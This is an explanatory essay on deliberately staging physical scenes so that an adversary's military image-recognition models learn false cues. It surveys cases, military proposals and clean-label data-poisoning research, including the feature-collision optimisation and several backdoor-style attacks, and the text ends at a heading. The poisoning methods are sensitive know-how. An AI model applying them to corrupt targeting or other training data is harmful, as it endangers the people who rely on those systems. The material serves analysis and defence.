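# Shaping what enemy sensors collect in order to poison military training data

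## How reconnaissance imagery becomes training data

Armed forces use machine-learning models to find vehicles, aircraft and people in imagery from their drones and satellites. A model learns to recognise a tank from thousands of labelled examples, and when the tank belongs to a foreign army, the most useful examples are pictures of that army's own vehicles. The foreign army therefore has some influence over the model, because it decides where its vehicles park and what stands next to them. If it expects the pictures to be used for training, it can arrange the scene so that the model learns an association that holds in peacetime and fails in war.

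This is a form of data poisoning, which means changing what a model learns by influencing its training data. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* (Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, 2022) gives a hypothetical example for a military readership. An adversary paints a red star on the armoured vehicles that it suspects are under surveillance. The model learns that enemy armour has red stars, and in wartime the adversary sends out vehicles without them. The example is rather crude, but it includes every part of the method. The collecting side is the force that gathers the imagery or signals, labels them and trains the model. The staging side is the force that arranges what the sensors will record. A staged scene is the arrangement it makes from real vehicles and real objects.

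### What the models compute

A classifier takes an image, usually a small crop around one object, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as 0.9 for launcher, 0.07 for truck, and the remainder spread over the other labels. It contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the model on an image that a person has labeled, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have given that label a higher probability. Training usually minimizes the average of −ln p over all the training images, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. An image's −ln p is about 0.11 when p = 0.9 and 2.3 when p = 0.1. Because the average depends only on p, the model can learn to rely on any pattern of pixels that raises p, whether it comes from the missile tubes, the gravel or something parked alongside.

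An object detector takes a whole frame, draws boxes around the things it finds, and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Whoever runs the detector sets the minimum score for a box to count as a detection. Lowering this threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Modern detectors generally identify what is in a box using a wider patch of the frame, so the ground and neighbouring objects can affect the result.

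Developers judge a model on a test set, a group of labelled images kept out of the training set. A good score means that what the model learned carries over to new images of the same sort, but not necessarily to other images. If the developers split one collection at random into training and test sets, any regularity in the collection will appear in both, and a model that relies on that regularity will still score well.

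Few forces have enough pictures of a rare weapon, such as a launcher, to train a model from scratch. They commonly use fine-tuning instead, which means taking a model already trained on a very large general collection of images and training it further on a small specialised one. The model learns general features such as edges, wheels and shadows from the large collection, and learns what the launcher looks like from the small one. A few hundred images may therefore determine most of what the model learns about the launcher, and these are the images that the launcher's owner can influence.

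Some of this imagery comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and builds a picture from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. An ordinary radar with an antenna of length D and wavelength λ can separate two objects at distance R only if they are at least roughly λR/D apart along the flight path. For a 5-metre antenna at 700 kilometres and a 3-centimetre wavelength, that is about 4 kilometres, which is too coarse to find vehicles. SAR records echoes along a stretch of its path, and a computer combines them as though one enormous antenna, the "synthetic aperture", had received them. In the basic mode, this reduces the required separation to about D/2, or 2.5 metres. The result looks like a grainy black-and-white photograph, but brightness shows how strongly a surface reflects the pulse back to the radar. Metal corners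 look bright, smooth tarmac looks dark, and the same vehicle can look quite different after turning a few degrees.

### Maven's drone video and Ukraine's frames

The longest-running public case of a force training models on imagery gathered in operations against an adversary is Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a Marine Corps thesis, recounts that Maven began with computer vision for drone video. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists named the sources as the small ScanEagle and the larger MQ-1C Gray Eagle and MQ-9 Reaper, all drones that the United States was using against the Islamic State (ISIS). The initial goal was to detect objects in as many as 38 categories, according to a Gizmodo report quoted by Best Practice AI. It is less clear how much of the labelled material showed ISIS fighters and vehicles and how much showed ordinary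 traffic. Maven is therefore good evidence that a force builds models around footage from a campaign, but only indirect evidence that it trains them to recognise its enemy's equipment that way.

Maven has since grown into a much broader product. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that an October 2026 licence opened the Maven Smart System to every Marine command, and that the system draws on drone video, satellite imagery, intelligence reports and maps. Defense Department officials credit it with helping to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. This shows how heavily the United States relies on the system, but not what data its current models were trained on.

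Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million annotated battlefield frames, mostly from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' combat management system, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's August 2026 release, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The frames cover tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets. Euromaidan Press, in *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*, called it a curated dataset of Russian military targets. Some outlets wrote of five million videos, but the ministry counts frames, which are single stills. Neighbouring stills from one video are nearly identical, so the number of separate scenes is probably far smaller. The ministry says that a detector trained on this material processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. It gives no false-alarm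 rate, so the 70% is hard to judge.

A second Ukrainian platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, holds visual and thermal datasets of aerial targets, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. The targets include the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, and service members collected the data. By June 2026 more than 100 Ukrainian companies were using the Dataroom to train models, the ministry announced in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Russia also gathers combat data for its own target-lock systems, according to 24tv.ua's *Понад 5 мільйонів бойових відео для навчання ШІ* (over 5 million combat videos for training AI). Both armies are therefore collecting sides, and either could act as a staging side against the other.

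Allies can now train models on footage shot by Ukraine's forces. Ukraine's then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered them a way to do so in March 2026 (The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*). Britain signed an agreement for access on 24 August (UK government, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*), and a defence source said that target identification was among the uses under consideration (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). A month later Britain invited up to a dozen companies to apply. Ukraine anonymises the data, releases them after a delay and does not let companies download them (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Denmark followed on 18 November, with terms that let Danish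 developers train, fine-tune and evaluate models on the platform without direct access to the dataset (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026, *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI*).

That arrangement has good security reasons, but it also lets a regularity in one army's footage pass into models in several countries, whose engineers have less chance to notice it by looking through the images. Similar material is also available commercially. DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (2026) reported that Enabled Intelligence, a labelling company in Virginia, was adding drone footage from Ukraine to the datasets it provides to government and commercial customers. The half-million hours in the headline is the vendor's figure.

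Both the American and the Ukrainian collections come from active wars, however. A tank under fire in Donetsk is behaving as tanks do in war, and its crew has little time to stage scenes for a future model. The worry about staged scenes poisoning training data applies to peacetime images of garrisons, exercises and parades. It is reasonable to suppose that forces train on these too, since they often have nothing else before a war, but Maven and Avengers Labs are not evidence that they do.

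### One photograph from sensor to weapon

An overhead photograph might show a missile launcher in a garrison yard with a water trailer parked next to it. The side collecting the imagery chose the sensor, area and day, within the limits set by orbits, weather and air defences. It will want varied images. Starck and colleagues mention varying light, differing angles, limited exposure, and infrared as well as daylight images. The side staging the scene has the most freedom at this point because it owns the launcher, trailer and yard, but it does not know which of many passes overhead will produce a picture that anyone keeps.

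Most reconnaissance images are never used. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that before Maven, a team of analysts working around the clock could exploit only a fraction of the data from one drone's sensors. To build a training set, someone on the collecting side has to decide which kinds of object the model must recognise and pull out the frames that show them. Tags make this easy in the Ukrainian dataset. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* gives the example of a company building an interceptor for Shahed drones, which can take thousands of Shahed images and skip the tanks and trenches. The staging side does not choose the frames, but its images are more likely to be selected if they show something rare. A force with a million pictures of lorries can discard most of them, but it will probably keep every usable picture of a launcher if it has only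 a few hundred.

A person, who need not be a military analyst, then draws a box around the launcher and labels it. In October 2017 Google, then a Maven contractor, sent raw overhead images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a company that farms out small tasks to online workers, as The Intercept (2019) found from internal emails. Google's engineers improved the guidelines over the following month as results came in. Labels were still scarce. Breaking Defense, in a report from Maven's early years, quoted Todd Myers of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as saying that "even Google doesn't have enough labeled training data". Raw images, however, are abundant, and Starck and colleagues argue that there are too many for analysts to verify that each one shows a real enemy vehicle. The side staging the scene cannot write the label, but it can try to mislead the person who does.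 In the garrison photograph, the launcher is real and correctly labelled, but the labeller has no reason to mention the trailer unless trailers are on the list of things to label.

The collecting side's engineers control training. They choose the starting model and how often each kind of object appears. They commonly repeat images of a rare class or give them extra weight, because a model can otherwise score well without learning to recognize that class. The staging side can affect training only through what the images already contain, though repeating its images increases their effect on the model.

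Testing a model requires choosing both the test images and a pass mark. Tiền Phong's *Ukraine mở kho hơn 5 triệu video chiến trường* (Ukraine opens a store of more than 5 million battlefield videos) reports that Avengers Labs models are judged partly on how often they misidentify or miss objects. One company head put his model's false alarms during training below 5%, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays The New York Times. That is the company's own figure, and even if it is right, a result on images from one collection doesn't show how the model will perform when the scenery changes. Maven had this problem without any enemy interference. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a newsletter summary, noted that its training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate dropped in other terrain. In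 tests it identified about 60% of objects, against 84% for human analysts. The side staging scenes for enemy sensors cannot choose the test images, but it has shaped them too if they come from the same garrisons as the training images.

Once fielded, a model processes scenes that nobody selected. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, Maven's first product went to the Middle East in December 2017, and a week into combat trials it recognised people, vehicles and building types with about 80% accuracy. The team revised the algorithm six times in about eight days, according to a press report reposted by UAS Vision. Users' corrections can also become training data. Deborah Frincke, then research director of the US National Security Agency, told a conference covered by Breaking Defense that her agency's analysts could give each output a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and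 that the models improved as a result. Such revision could in principle repair a bad association, provided that someone notices the errors in time. Some Ukrainian models are used much closer to the decision to fire. Tiền Phong describes a soldier picking a category such as tanks before launch, after which the drone's software searches for targets of that kind, although most current systems still require an operator to confirm the strike. At this stage the side staging the scenes again controls what the sensor sees, and it can send the launcher out without the trailer.

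### The launcher and the water trailer

Suppose the collecting side has 50,000 labelled images. The missile launcher appears in 500 of them, all taken at the same five garrisons. The other 49,500 show other things, such as trucks, tanks, farm machinery and empty yards.

The staging side has ordered its garrisons to keep a water trailer next to the launcher whenever the launcher is in the open. Crews mostly comply, and a trailer stands beside the launcher in 450 of the 500 launcher images. Water trailers are ordinary equipment, so they also appear in 495 of the other 49,500 images.

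| | Water trailer in the image | No water trailer |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher in the image | 450 | 50 |
| No launcher | 495 | 49,005 |

Every label in this dataset is correct. The trailer is a planted cue, a feature that the staging side makes appear with a target but that isn't part of it. The launcher can fire without the trailer, and in war the crews can leave the trailer behind or park it beside something else. The numbers are invented for illustration and kept round to simplify the arithmetic.

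## What counts as poisoning by staging, and what is ordinary deception

Whether the trailer order counts as poisoning depends partly on why the staging side gave it. If crews keep a water trailer beside the launcher because they need water, that isn't poisoning, even though a model trained on the pictures would learn the same association.

Poisoning by staging is therefore deception that meets three conditions. Under the access condition, the staging side controls the scene but not the dataset. It arranges vehicles, objects, emissions or behaviour, and the collecting side does all the recording, selecting and labelling. Under the learning condition, the deception works through what a model later learns from those recordings. Under the intent condition, the staging side intends that effect.

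A thought experiment makes the learning condition exact. Suppose two models are trained in the same way on different pictures. Model A learns from pictures of launchers standing wherever their crews happened to leave them. Model B learns from the same number of pictures of the same launchers, but with the staging side's trailers beside them. Both models then see a wartime picture of a launcher standing alone. If A recognises it and B does not, with A giving the label "launcher" a probability of 0.9, say, and B giving it 0.4, the staging has worked through learning. A camouflage net over the launcher might also lower A's probability, perhaps to 0.3, but it would do so by changing the picture rather than the model.

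A backdoor needs both changes. Model B would recognise the launcher standing alone and fail to recognise it only when the picture included a trigger, such as a particular object on the launcher's roof. The trigger would not affect model A.

Researchers can run this comparison in a laboratory, where they control both datasets. Nobody can run it on a real collection, because the pictures that would have been taken without the staging don't exist.

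### Camouflage, evasion and tampering

| Practice | What the deceiver changes | What goes wrong | Must a model train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | The look of a real target | A person or model misses the target | No |
| Decoy | The number of apparent targets | A person or model accepts a false one | No |
| Evasion | The input to a trained model | The model gives a wrong answer | No |
| Tampering with stored data | Files, labels or training code | The model learns from altered material | Yes |
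| Conditioning analysts | What people see again and again | People stop treating it as a warning | No, people do the learning |
| Poisoning by staging | The scene that sensors record | The model learns an association that later fails | Yes |

These categories overlap. A net that hides a tank from a human analyst is camouflage, and if it also defeats a trained detector, it is evasion too. Kwik's *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* treats measures against AI as a continuation of older ones, such as smoke against laser-guided munitions, thermal camouflage against infrared cameras and jammers against radar. Poisoning by staging differs from all of these because it acts on equipment the enemy has not finished building, rather than on a sensor or weapon in use at the time.

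The difference affects how much a deceiver has to do. Strom, the Marine officer whose thesis recounted Maven's beginnings, compared evasion with poisoning on simulated data. He generated two clusters of points on a plane and separated them by linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that draws a straight boundary between groups. For evasion, he altered the point to be classified until it crossed the boundary. For poisoning, he altered a single training point until the boundary moved far enough to put the target on the wrong side. Over 10,000 trials, the poisoning change was on average about 165 times as large as the evasion change. The poisoned classifiers were also only 77.5% as accurate as before, a loss that a routine test would probably expose.

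This is a toy problem, and Strom gave his attacker complete knowledge of the data and the method. He also allowed only one poisoned point, whereas an army can influence hundreds of pictures. The factor of 165 is therefore not a reliable guide to launchers, but it does illustrate a general disadvantage of poisoning. The deceiver has to change a whole model to change one answer. In return, an army that succeeds does not need to disguise each vehicle when war comes.

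Tampering with stored data also works by changing what a model learns, but it requires access to the enemy's data. Someone has to break into a server, recruit an employee or alter a file on its way to the training set. Staging does not require this access, because the army uses its own vehicles on its own ground.

Pictures on the open internet fall close to the border between staging and tampering. Strom imagined a force that trains a vehicle recogniser on images collected from the web, and an attacker who posts correctly tagged but subtly altered pictures there. This is tampering because the attacker edits images rather than arranging a scene, even though it never enters the collecting side's systems. Publishing an unaltered photograph of a launcher with its planted trailer would still be staging, because the deception would be in the scene photographed.

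### Decoy guns at Zhurihe

The PLA, China's armed forces, has tried deception against AI-assisted targeting at its Zhurihe training grounds. *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, by Peter W. Singer and Tye Graham (Defense One, November 2025), describes the exercise. The Blue Force fired on what it took to be the Red Force's artillery and appeared to destroy it. When Blue began moving to avoid return fire, exercise control stopped the action and announced that Blue had lost more than half of its firing units. The Red commander said he had filled the range with decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which reproduced the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified them as real, and Blue had given away its positions by shooting at them.

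This was successful ordinary deception. It meets the intent condition only in the loose sense that Red meant to deceive, and it does not meet the learning condition because Blue's models had finished training before the exercise. The decoys fooled the models through the sensor data they produced that night. It is also unclear from the account how much the AI contributed to the mistake, since people using ordinary sensors have shot at dummy guns for generations.

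Blue would probably have benefited from training on its recordings afterwards. The Red commander revealed the ruse after the exercise, so an engineer could have found out which guns were false, labelled them as decoys and taught the next model to tell them apart from real ones. By contrast, a side that stages scenes in peacetime needs the recordings to enter the enemy's training set without the enemy learning of the ruse.

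### Tyres on Russian bombers

In 2023 satellite photographs began to show Russian bombers parked with car tyres across their wings and fuselages. Many observers first thought the tyres were crude armour against small drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered another explanation, saying that many computer vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft from above once tyres cover its wings. Tyres could also disrupt some missiles that compare the view from their seeker with a stored image of the target.

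On Moore's account, the tyres are a form of evasion. They change the picture that reaches a trained model or seeker, and they would work equally well if no one ever trained a model on photographs of them. Her remark is about how tyres affect recognition software, and it doesn't establish why Russian ground crews use them.

The tyres could still help or harm later models. A collecting side that has photographed the bombers for a year can label them correctly and train a model to recognise bombers with tyres, so the tyres stop working as a disguise. But if nearly every recent picture of that bomber type includes tyres, the model may learn to associate the type with them and do worse on a bare aircraft. Russia could then exploit the error by removing the tyres. That would be poisoning by staging if Russia had laid the tyres to cause this error, but there is no public evidence that it did.

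### Egypt's mobilisations before October 1973

During 1973 Egypt repeatedly called up reservists and held exercises near the Suez Canal. In the spring Israel responded by raising its readiness, at considerable expense, but no attack came. When Egyptian forces massed again in the autumn, Israeli military intelligence judged that they were probably holding another exercise. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

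This closely resembles the trailer example. Until October, every entry in the Israeli record was correct, because the forces had mobilised and had not attacked. An analyst who estimated the chance of war from that record alone would have grown steadily less worried. Laplace's rule estimates this chance as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of mobilisations so far and s is the number that ended in war. With no history it gives 1/2. After ten harmless mobilisations it gives 1/12, or about 8%, and after twenty it gives 1/22, or about 4.5%. The rule assumes that the next mobilisation will resemble the earlier ones, but the side doing the mobilising can make it different.

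The mobilisations still fall outside the definition, because people did the learning. Repetition was also only one cause of the Israeli error. Israeli intelligence firmly believed that Egypt would not go to war before it had acquired weapons able to strike deep into Israel. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, later described the spring alarm as part of a deception plan, but historians disagree about how much of it he had planned as deception.

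Excluding cases where the learner was human is useful because people and models call for different evidence and different remedies. A commander can ask an analyst why he expects another exercise, and the analyst may reconsider. Engineers can retrain a model without the suspect months and measure what changes. The exclusion may still seem arbitrary, because Egypt's mobilisations would have poisoned a warning model trained on the same record, provided that Egypt had meant them to.

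### A decoy that enters a training set

Decoys are the hardest case for the definition. Defense One reports that the Chinese company JX Gauss advertises inflatable, full-size radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. One of these could draw a missile, and the image from the missile's seeker or a drone overhead could later go into a training set.

The effect on the next model depends on how the collecting side labels the picture. If it has found out that the vehicle was a balloon, it can label it as a decoy, which improves the next model. If it has not, it labels the picture as a real radar vehicle. The next model then learns to associate a balloon's seams and proportions with a radar, and becomes more likely to mistake other balloons for radars. The decoy has this effect through training, even though the staging side never touched the dataset. Whether this counts as deliberate poisoning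 depends on intent. If the army that inflated the decoy only wanted the enemy to waste a missile, it contaminated the training set by accident. If it also expected the picture to mislead the next model, the balloon was both an ordinary decoy and a means of poisoning.

The definition therefore classifies operations rather than objects. Intent hardly matters to the engineer on the collecting side, because the model fails in the same way and the same checks apply whether or not someone planned the failure. Intent does matter to anyone who wants to say that one country has attacked another's AI. Without the intent condition, ordinary motor pool habits would count as attacks, including the innocent use of the water trailer.

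### Who has proposed it

Several military writers have suggested influencing what an enemy's AI learns. Most of them mean tampering, and the few who describe something close to staging rarely explain how the recordings would reach a training set.

The closest thing to a proposal for staging is *Operations in deception*, Jacob Simpson's October 2020 essay in The Forge, a professional website of the Australian Department of Defence. It describes a "sensing grid", a future network that would fuse images, signals and reports into one picture and recommend responses. The grid's algorithms would sort activity by features such as the number of flights, ship movements and radar signals, and flag anything abnormal. Simpson pointed out that there is no real data from a war that has not happened, so the designers would have to train the system largely on simulations built from intelligence assessments.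 He suggested that Australia could therefore use counterintelligence and strategic deception to distort those assessments, "essentially encouraging them to poison their own data". He listed cyberattacks that insert false data into the training set as a separate option.

This only partly fits the definition. Simpson's deception works by changing what the people who write the simulation believe, and Australia could do that with a planted document as easily as with a staged exercise. Later in the essay, he wrote that if the enemy's system keeps learning from live data, Australian forces could create false patterns of life until the algorithm classified abnormal behaviour as normal. He borrowed the idea from computer security, where an intruder may increase its presence in a network so slowly that the monitoring software comes to classify it as normal. This second method meets all three conditions,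 though Simpson called it "model corruption" and kept the term "data poisoning" for what happens before a system goes live.

He did not expect poisoning done before a war to help for long, because the system would learn from its mistakes once fighting began. This is somewhat at odds with his other proposal, since a system that updates constantly is easier to mislead with a false pattern in peacetime but also recovers faster when the pattern breaks.

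The Chinese officers Xu and Shi (2021) made a similar argument in *警惕作战筹划中的“数据风险”* (beware of "data risks" in operational planning), an article in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces. They began with the Normandy landings. By their account, the Allies flew two reconnaissance sorties to the Calais area for every one to Normandy, and bombed two targets there for every one in Normandy, so that a German officer who counted them would expect the landings at Calais. The flights and bombs were real, and only their proportions were misleading. Xu and Shi then turned to machines that learn from data to recognise targets and plan strikes. They predicted that deception would be used in peace as well as war, and against machines as well as people. They warned that an enemy could generate bad data by shifting its forces, showing false targets or deploying virtual units, and that this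 data would easily "infect" intelligent weapons.

Most of Xu and Shi's advice is defensive and concerns cleaning and checking data, but they end by urging officers to become good at making and using bad data to hide their own intentions and disrupt the enemy's decisions. Their short article includes physical means, a peacetime setting and a machine that learns, but they do not recommend that the PLA stage scenes for an enemy's future training set.

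The fuller Chinese scheme came out in May 2025, when PLA Daily described attacks on the data, algorithms and computing power that AI depends on. The original is almost certainly an article on counter-AI operations by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, which the paper printed on 20 May. *PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025) lists it among that month's military writing. According to Defense One's summary, the attack on algorithms uses crafted inputs and logic tricks to exploit weak spots in a model, while the attack on computing power ranges from strikes on data centres to flooding the enemy's processors with electromagnetic noise.

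The attack on data is the part that bears on staging. It includes injecting junk data and slipping in corrupted examples, which sounds like tampering. It also includes coatings and emitters that give a vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of another type, and even imitate its engine vibration. A side staging scenes could use these physical measures, but their stated aim is to mislead AI-assisted reconnaissance, which makes them decoys or evasion. The summary doesn't propose using disguised vehicles to supply the corrupted examples. A 2024 study by PLA researchers, which Defense One also cites, lists data pollution and backdoor insertion among its techniques without tying them to staged scenes.

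Newspaper articles by officers are not orders. In Defense Priorities' *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025), Lyle Goldstein, who directs the China initiative at Brown University's Watson Institute, judged that the PLA had been "moving swiftly in the direction of anti-AI tactics". Morris and colleagues, however, were struck by how openly the May articles described incompatible systems and officers who lack data skills. An army with those problems may find it easier to write about corrupting an enemy's training data than to do it. The drills that Defense One reports are also more conventional. In August 2023, for instance, an air force drone regiment made its pilots sort real targets from false ones.

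In Taiwan, Zhang recommended the same kind of measure against China in a navy journal article, *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*. He argued that the PLA's AI wargaming systems can fill gaps in their information and so undo Taiwan's efforts to conceal its forces. He proposed combining "data pollution" with tactical decoys. A staged fleet movement that entered the wargame's data would be both, but he listed the two together without presenting either as a means to the other.

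American proposals lean more clearly towards tampering. Major Aaron Conti, an Army lawyer, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should covertly corrupt the training data of adversaries such as China and Russia. He discussed switching labels and inserting backdoors, and thought the surest but riskiest method was to use a compromised engineer inside the adversary's programme. He also discussed gaining access through a foreign laboratory, a contractor or a data repository. He treated camouflage and decoys only as a supplement that might strengthen the effect of data already manipulated.

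Under Conti's legal argument, data poisoning is very different from arranging one's own garrison. He placed it under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress before a covert action. He also worried that a corrupted system might kill civilians and that the adversary would then blame the United States. He wrote that corrupted data "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification", and he rejected the stronger wording that it would ensure misidentification.

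*US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion article in C4ISRNET, called for a doctrine that would include polluting China's large language models, the systems behind chatbots. That proposal concerns text and involves no staged scenes. Starck and colleagues' imagined red star on armoured vehicles is still a clearer description of staging than any of these, but they offered it as a warning to their own side.

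### No confirmed case

No government or independent investigator appears to have publicly confirmed that one force has staged scenes to make another force's model learn the wrong thing. The public material consists of hypothetical examples, essays by individual officers, and exercises in ordinary deception.

General claims about data poisoning can make staging against military sensors seem better documented than it is. In July, Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2026) published a long report that calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". That is true of civilian systems, but none of the report's four illustrative cases involved arranging a physical scene for a military sensor. In those cases, users redirected Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, Wikipedia and the image collection LAION were manipulated, a Russian-linked network placed articles where language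 models may absorb them, and data for dosing the blood thinner warfarin were corrupted. INSS also lists targeting and reconnaissance among the systems that poisoning could affect, which is a judgement about risk. A September article from NDU Press (2026), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes the competition to degrade adversaries' analytics as "ongoing and accelerating". That description refers to a broad contest and doesn't identify a poisoned model.

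Confirming a case would require evidence from both sides. Evidence from the staging side, such as an order or a defector's testimony, would have to show that it arranged the scene to poison training data. Evidence from the collecting side would have to show that the pictures entered a training set and that the resulting model relied on the planted cue. The staging side would ruin its own work by publishing its evidence. The collecting side may never have noticed the poisoning, and if it has, it would do better to repair the model quietly and let the enemy keep believing the trick works.

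For these reasons, the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Suppose an attempt would have a 5% chance of becoming public by now. We would then be certain to see no confirmed case if nobody had tried, and 95% likely to see none if somebody had, so seeing none should barely change anyone's estimate. It also doesn't support the view that armies are already doing this, and advocates of staging have no success in the field to cite.

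## Poisoning with correct labels

No case has been confirmed in the field, so the evidence on whether staging could work comes from laboratory experiments. The closest ones study clean-label poisoning, in which every training example is correctly labelled. An inspector who checked the whole dataset would find frogs labelled "frog" and trucks labelled "truck", and would have no labels to correct. A model trained on that dataset would still make the mistake the attacker wanted.

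As with the launcher and its water trailer, the model can learn from anything in a picture that helps to predict the label. Most researchers have exploited this with changes too small to see. Parking a trailer is a much larger, visible change, so only some of their results apply to staged scenes.

### One altered image

Much of this research descends from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018). The paper's attacker picks a target, one image he wants the trained model to get wrong, such as a photograph of an airplane. He also picks a base, an ordinary image from the class he wants the model to mistake the target for, such as a frog. He alters the frog image slightly, and it enters the training set, where someone correctly labels it "frog". After training, the model classifies the airplane as a frog, although the attacker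 never altered the airplane photograph.

To make the altered image p, the attacker solves

p = argminₓ ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target, b is the base, and argminₓ means the image x that minimizes the rest of the expression. The function f gives the network's internal features for an image, which are the numbers in the last layer before the labels. The term ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the features of x and those of the target. It is small when the network represents the altered frog almost as it represents the airplane. The term ‖x − b‖² is the same sum for the pixels of x and the base, and it is small when the altered frog still looks like the original to a labeller. The number β sets how heavily visible changes are penalized.

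Suppose the network had only two features, with the frog at (1, 7) and the airplane at (8, 1). The unaltered frog has a pixel distance of zero, so its total is just the feature term, 7² + 6² = 85. Suppose an altered frog reaches (7, 2) at a squared pixel distance of 30. Its feature term is 1² + 1² = 2. With β = 0.1 its total is 2 + 3 = 5, so the attacker does much better to alter the frog. With β = 10 its total is 2 + 300 = 302, so the attacker does better to leave the frog as it was.

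The altered frog misleads the model because the last layer draws a boundary between classes in this feature space. The frog now sits among the airplanes but is labeled "frog", so training moves the boundary to put it on the frog side. The target airplane, which lies right next to it, ends up on that side too. The method is called feature collision because the two images are so close together in feature space.

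Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, a network already trained on a large, general image collection. They froze every layer except the last, which they trained to tell dogs from fish using 900 images of each. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single altered image, and the attack succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images started at 99.5% and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, so a routine test would not have revealed the attack.

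The perfect score can't be assumed to hold in other settings, because the test favored the attackers. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. The attackers also knew the frozen network's weights exactly.

The attack was harder when the victim retrained every layer, which the researchers tested with a small network and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. A single altered frog failed because retraining changed the early layers until its features again resembled those of other frogs, while the target airplane's features stayed about the same. The researchers then made about 50 poisons from different base images and blended the target into each as a watermark at 30% opacity. With these poisons, the model classified a target bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. It classified target airplanes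 as frogs in 53% of trials when the researchers chose the targets at random, and in 70% when they chose airplanes that the model already classified with the least confidence. Dropping the optimisation, the variety of base images or the watermark made the attack unreliable.

A force that freezes most of a public model and trains only the last layer on its reconnaissance images would therefore be more exposed than one that retrains the whole model. Once the network could adapt, the invisible change was no longer enough, and the attackers had to put part of the target into the picture.

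### Attacks that need less inside knowledge

Feature collision is tied to one network because other networks compute different features. A frog image whose features match an airplane's in one network may be far from matching them in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack for someone who cannot see the victim's model. The attacker trains substitute networks on similar data and makes several poisons whose features surround the target's instead of matching them.

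Surrounding the target with poisons works because the last layer is linear. It gives each feature vector φ a score w·φ + c, and a positive score means "frog". If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, then its score is the same weighted average of their scores. For example, a target halfway between poisons that score 2 and 4 scores 3. A last layer that correctly labels every poison "frog" must therefore mislabel the target "frog" too. Zhu and colleagues reported success rates of over 50% while poisoning 1% of the training set. Their attacker still had to know the victim's kind of data well enough to collect a similar set, which is much easier with public photographs than with another army's archive.

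In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) attacked networks trained from scratch, where feature collision fails because the features are not fixed. They treated the attack as one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is the victim's training, which finds the weights that best fit the clean and poisoned images together. The outer problem is to choose poisoned images for which those weights give the target the wrong label. Solving this exactly would mean repeating the victim's whole training run for every small change to a poison, so they simulated only two training steps ahead. They averaged the result over 24 networks at different stages of training so that the poisons would not depend on any one network. The poisons also worked on models trained through Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose internals they could not inspect.

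All of these attacks aim at one exact photograph. A side that stages scenes for enemy sensors would want the enemy's model to fail on a launcher seen from any direction, in unpredictable weather. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested how well an earlier method, Witches' Brew, handles this kind of variation, and found that it worked mainly when the viewpoint at test time was close to the one the attacker had used.

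Witches' Brew relies on the gradient, the push that an image gives to the model's weights during training. The attacker alters correctly labelled images until they push the weights in the same direction as the target would if it carried the wrong label. Chen and colleagues also matched the strength of the push, which is normally weak for correctly labelled images because the model already classifies them correctly. With ten photographs of a car from different angles and 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, their method made a standard network misclassify unseen views of the car 90% of the time, against 82% for matching direction alone. The rate was 56% on a harder set of 100 classes and 55% for objects that the team had photographed in two different scenes.

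Only the target was physical, although the title might suggest that they arranged physical objects for a camera to record. They made the poisons, as the earlier researchers had, by editing image files already in the training set.

### Pasted patterns and real sunglasses

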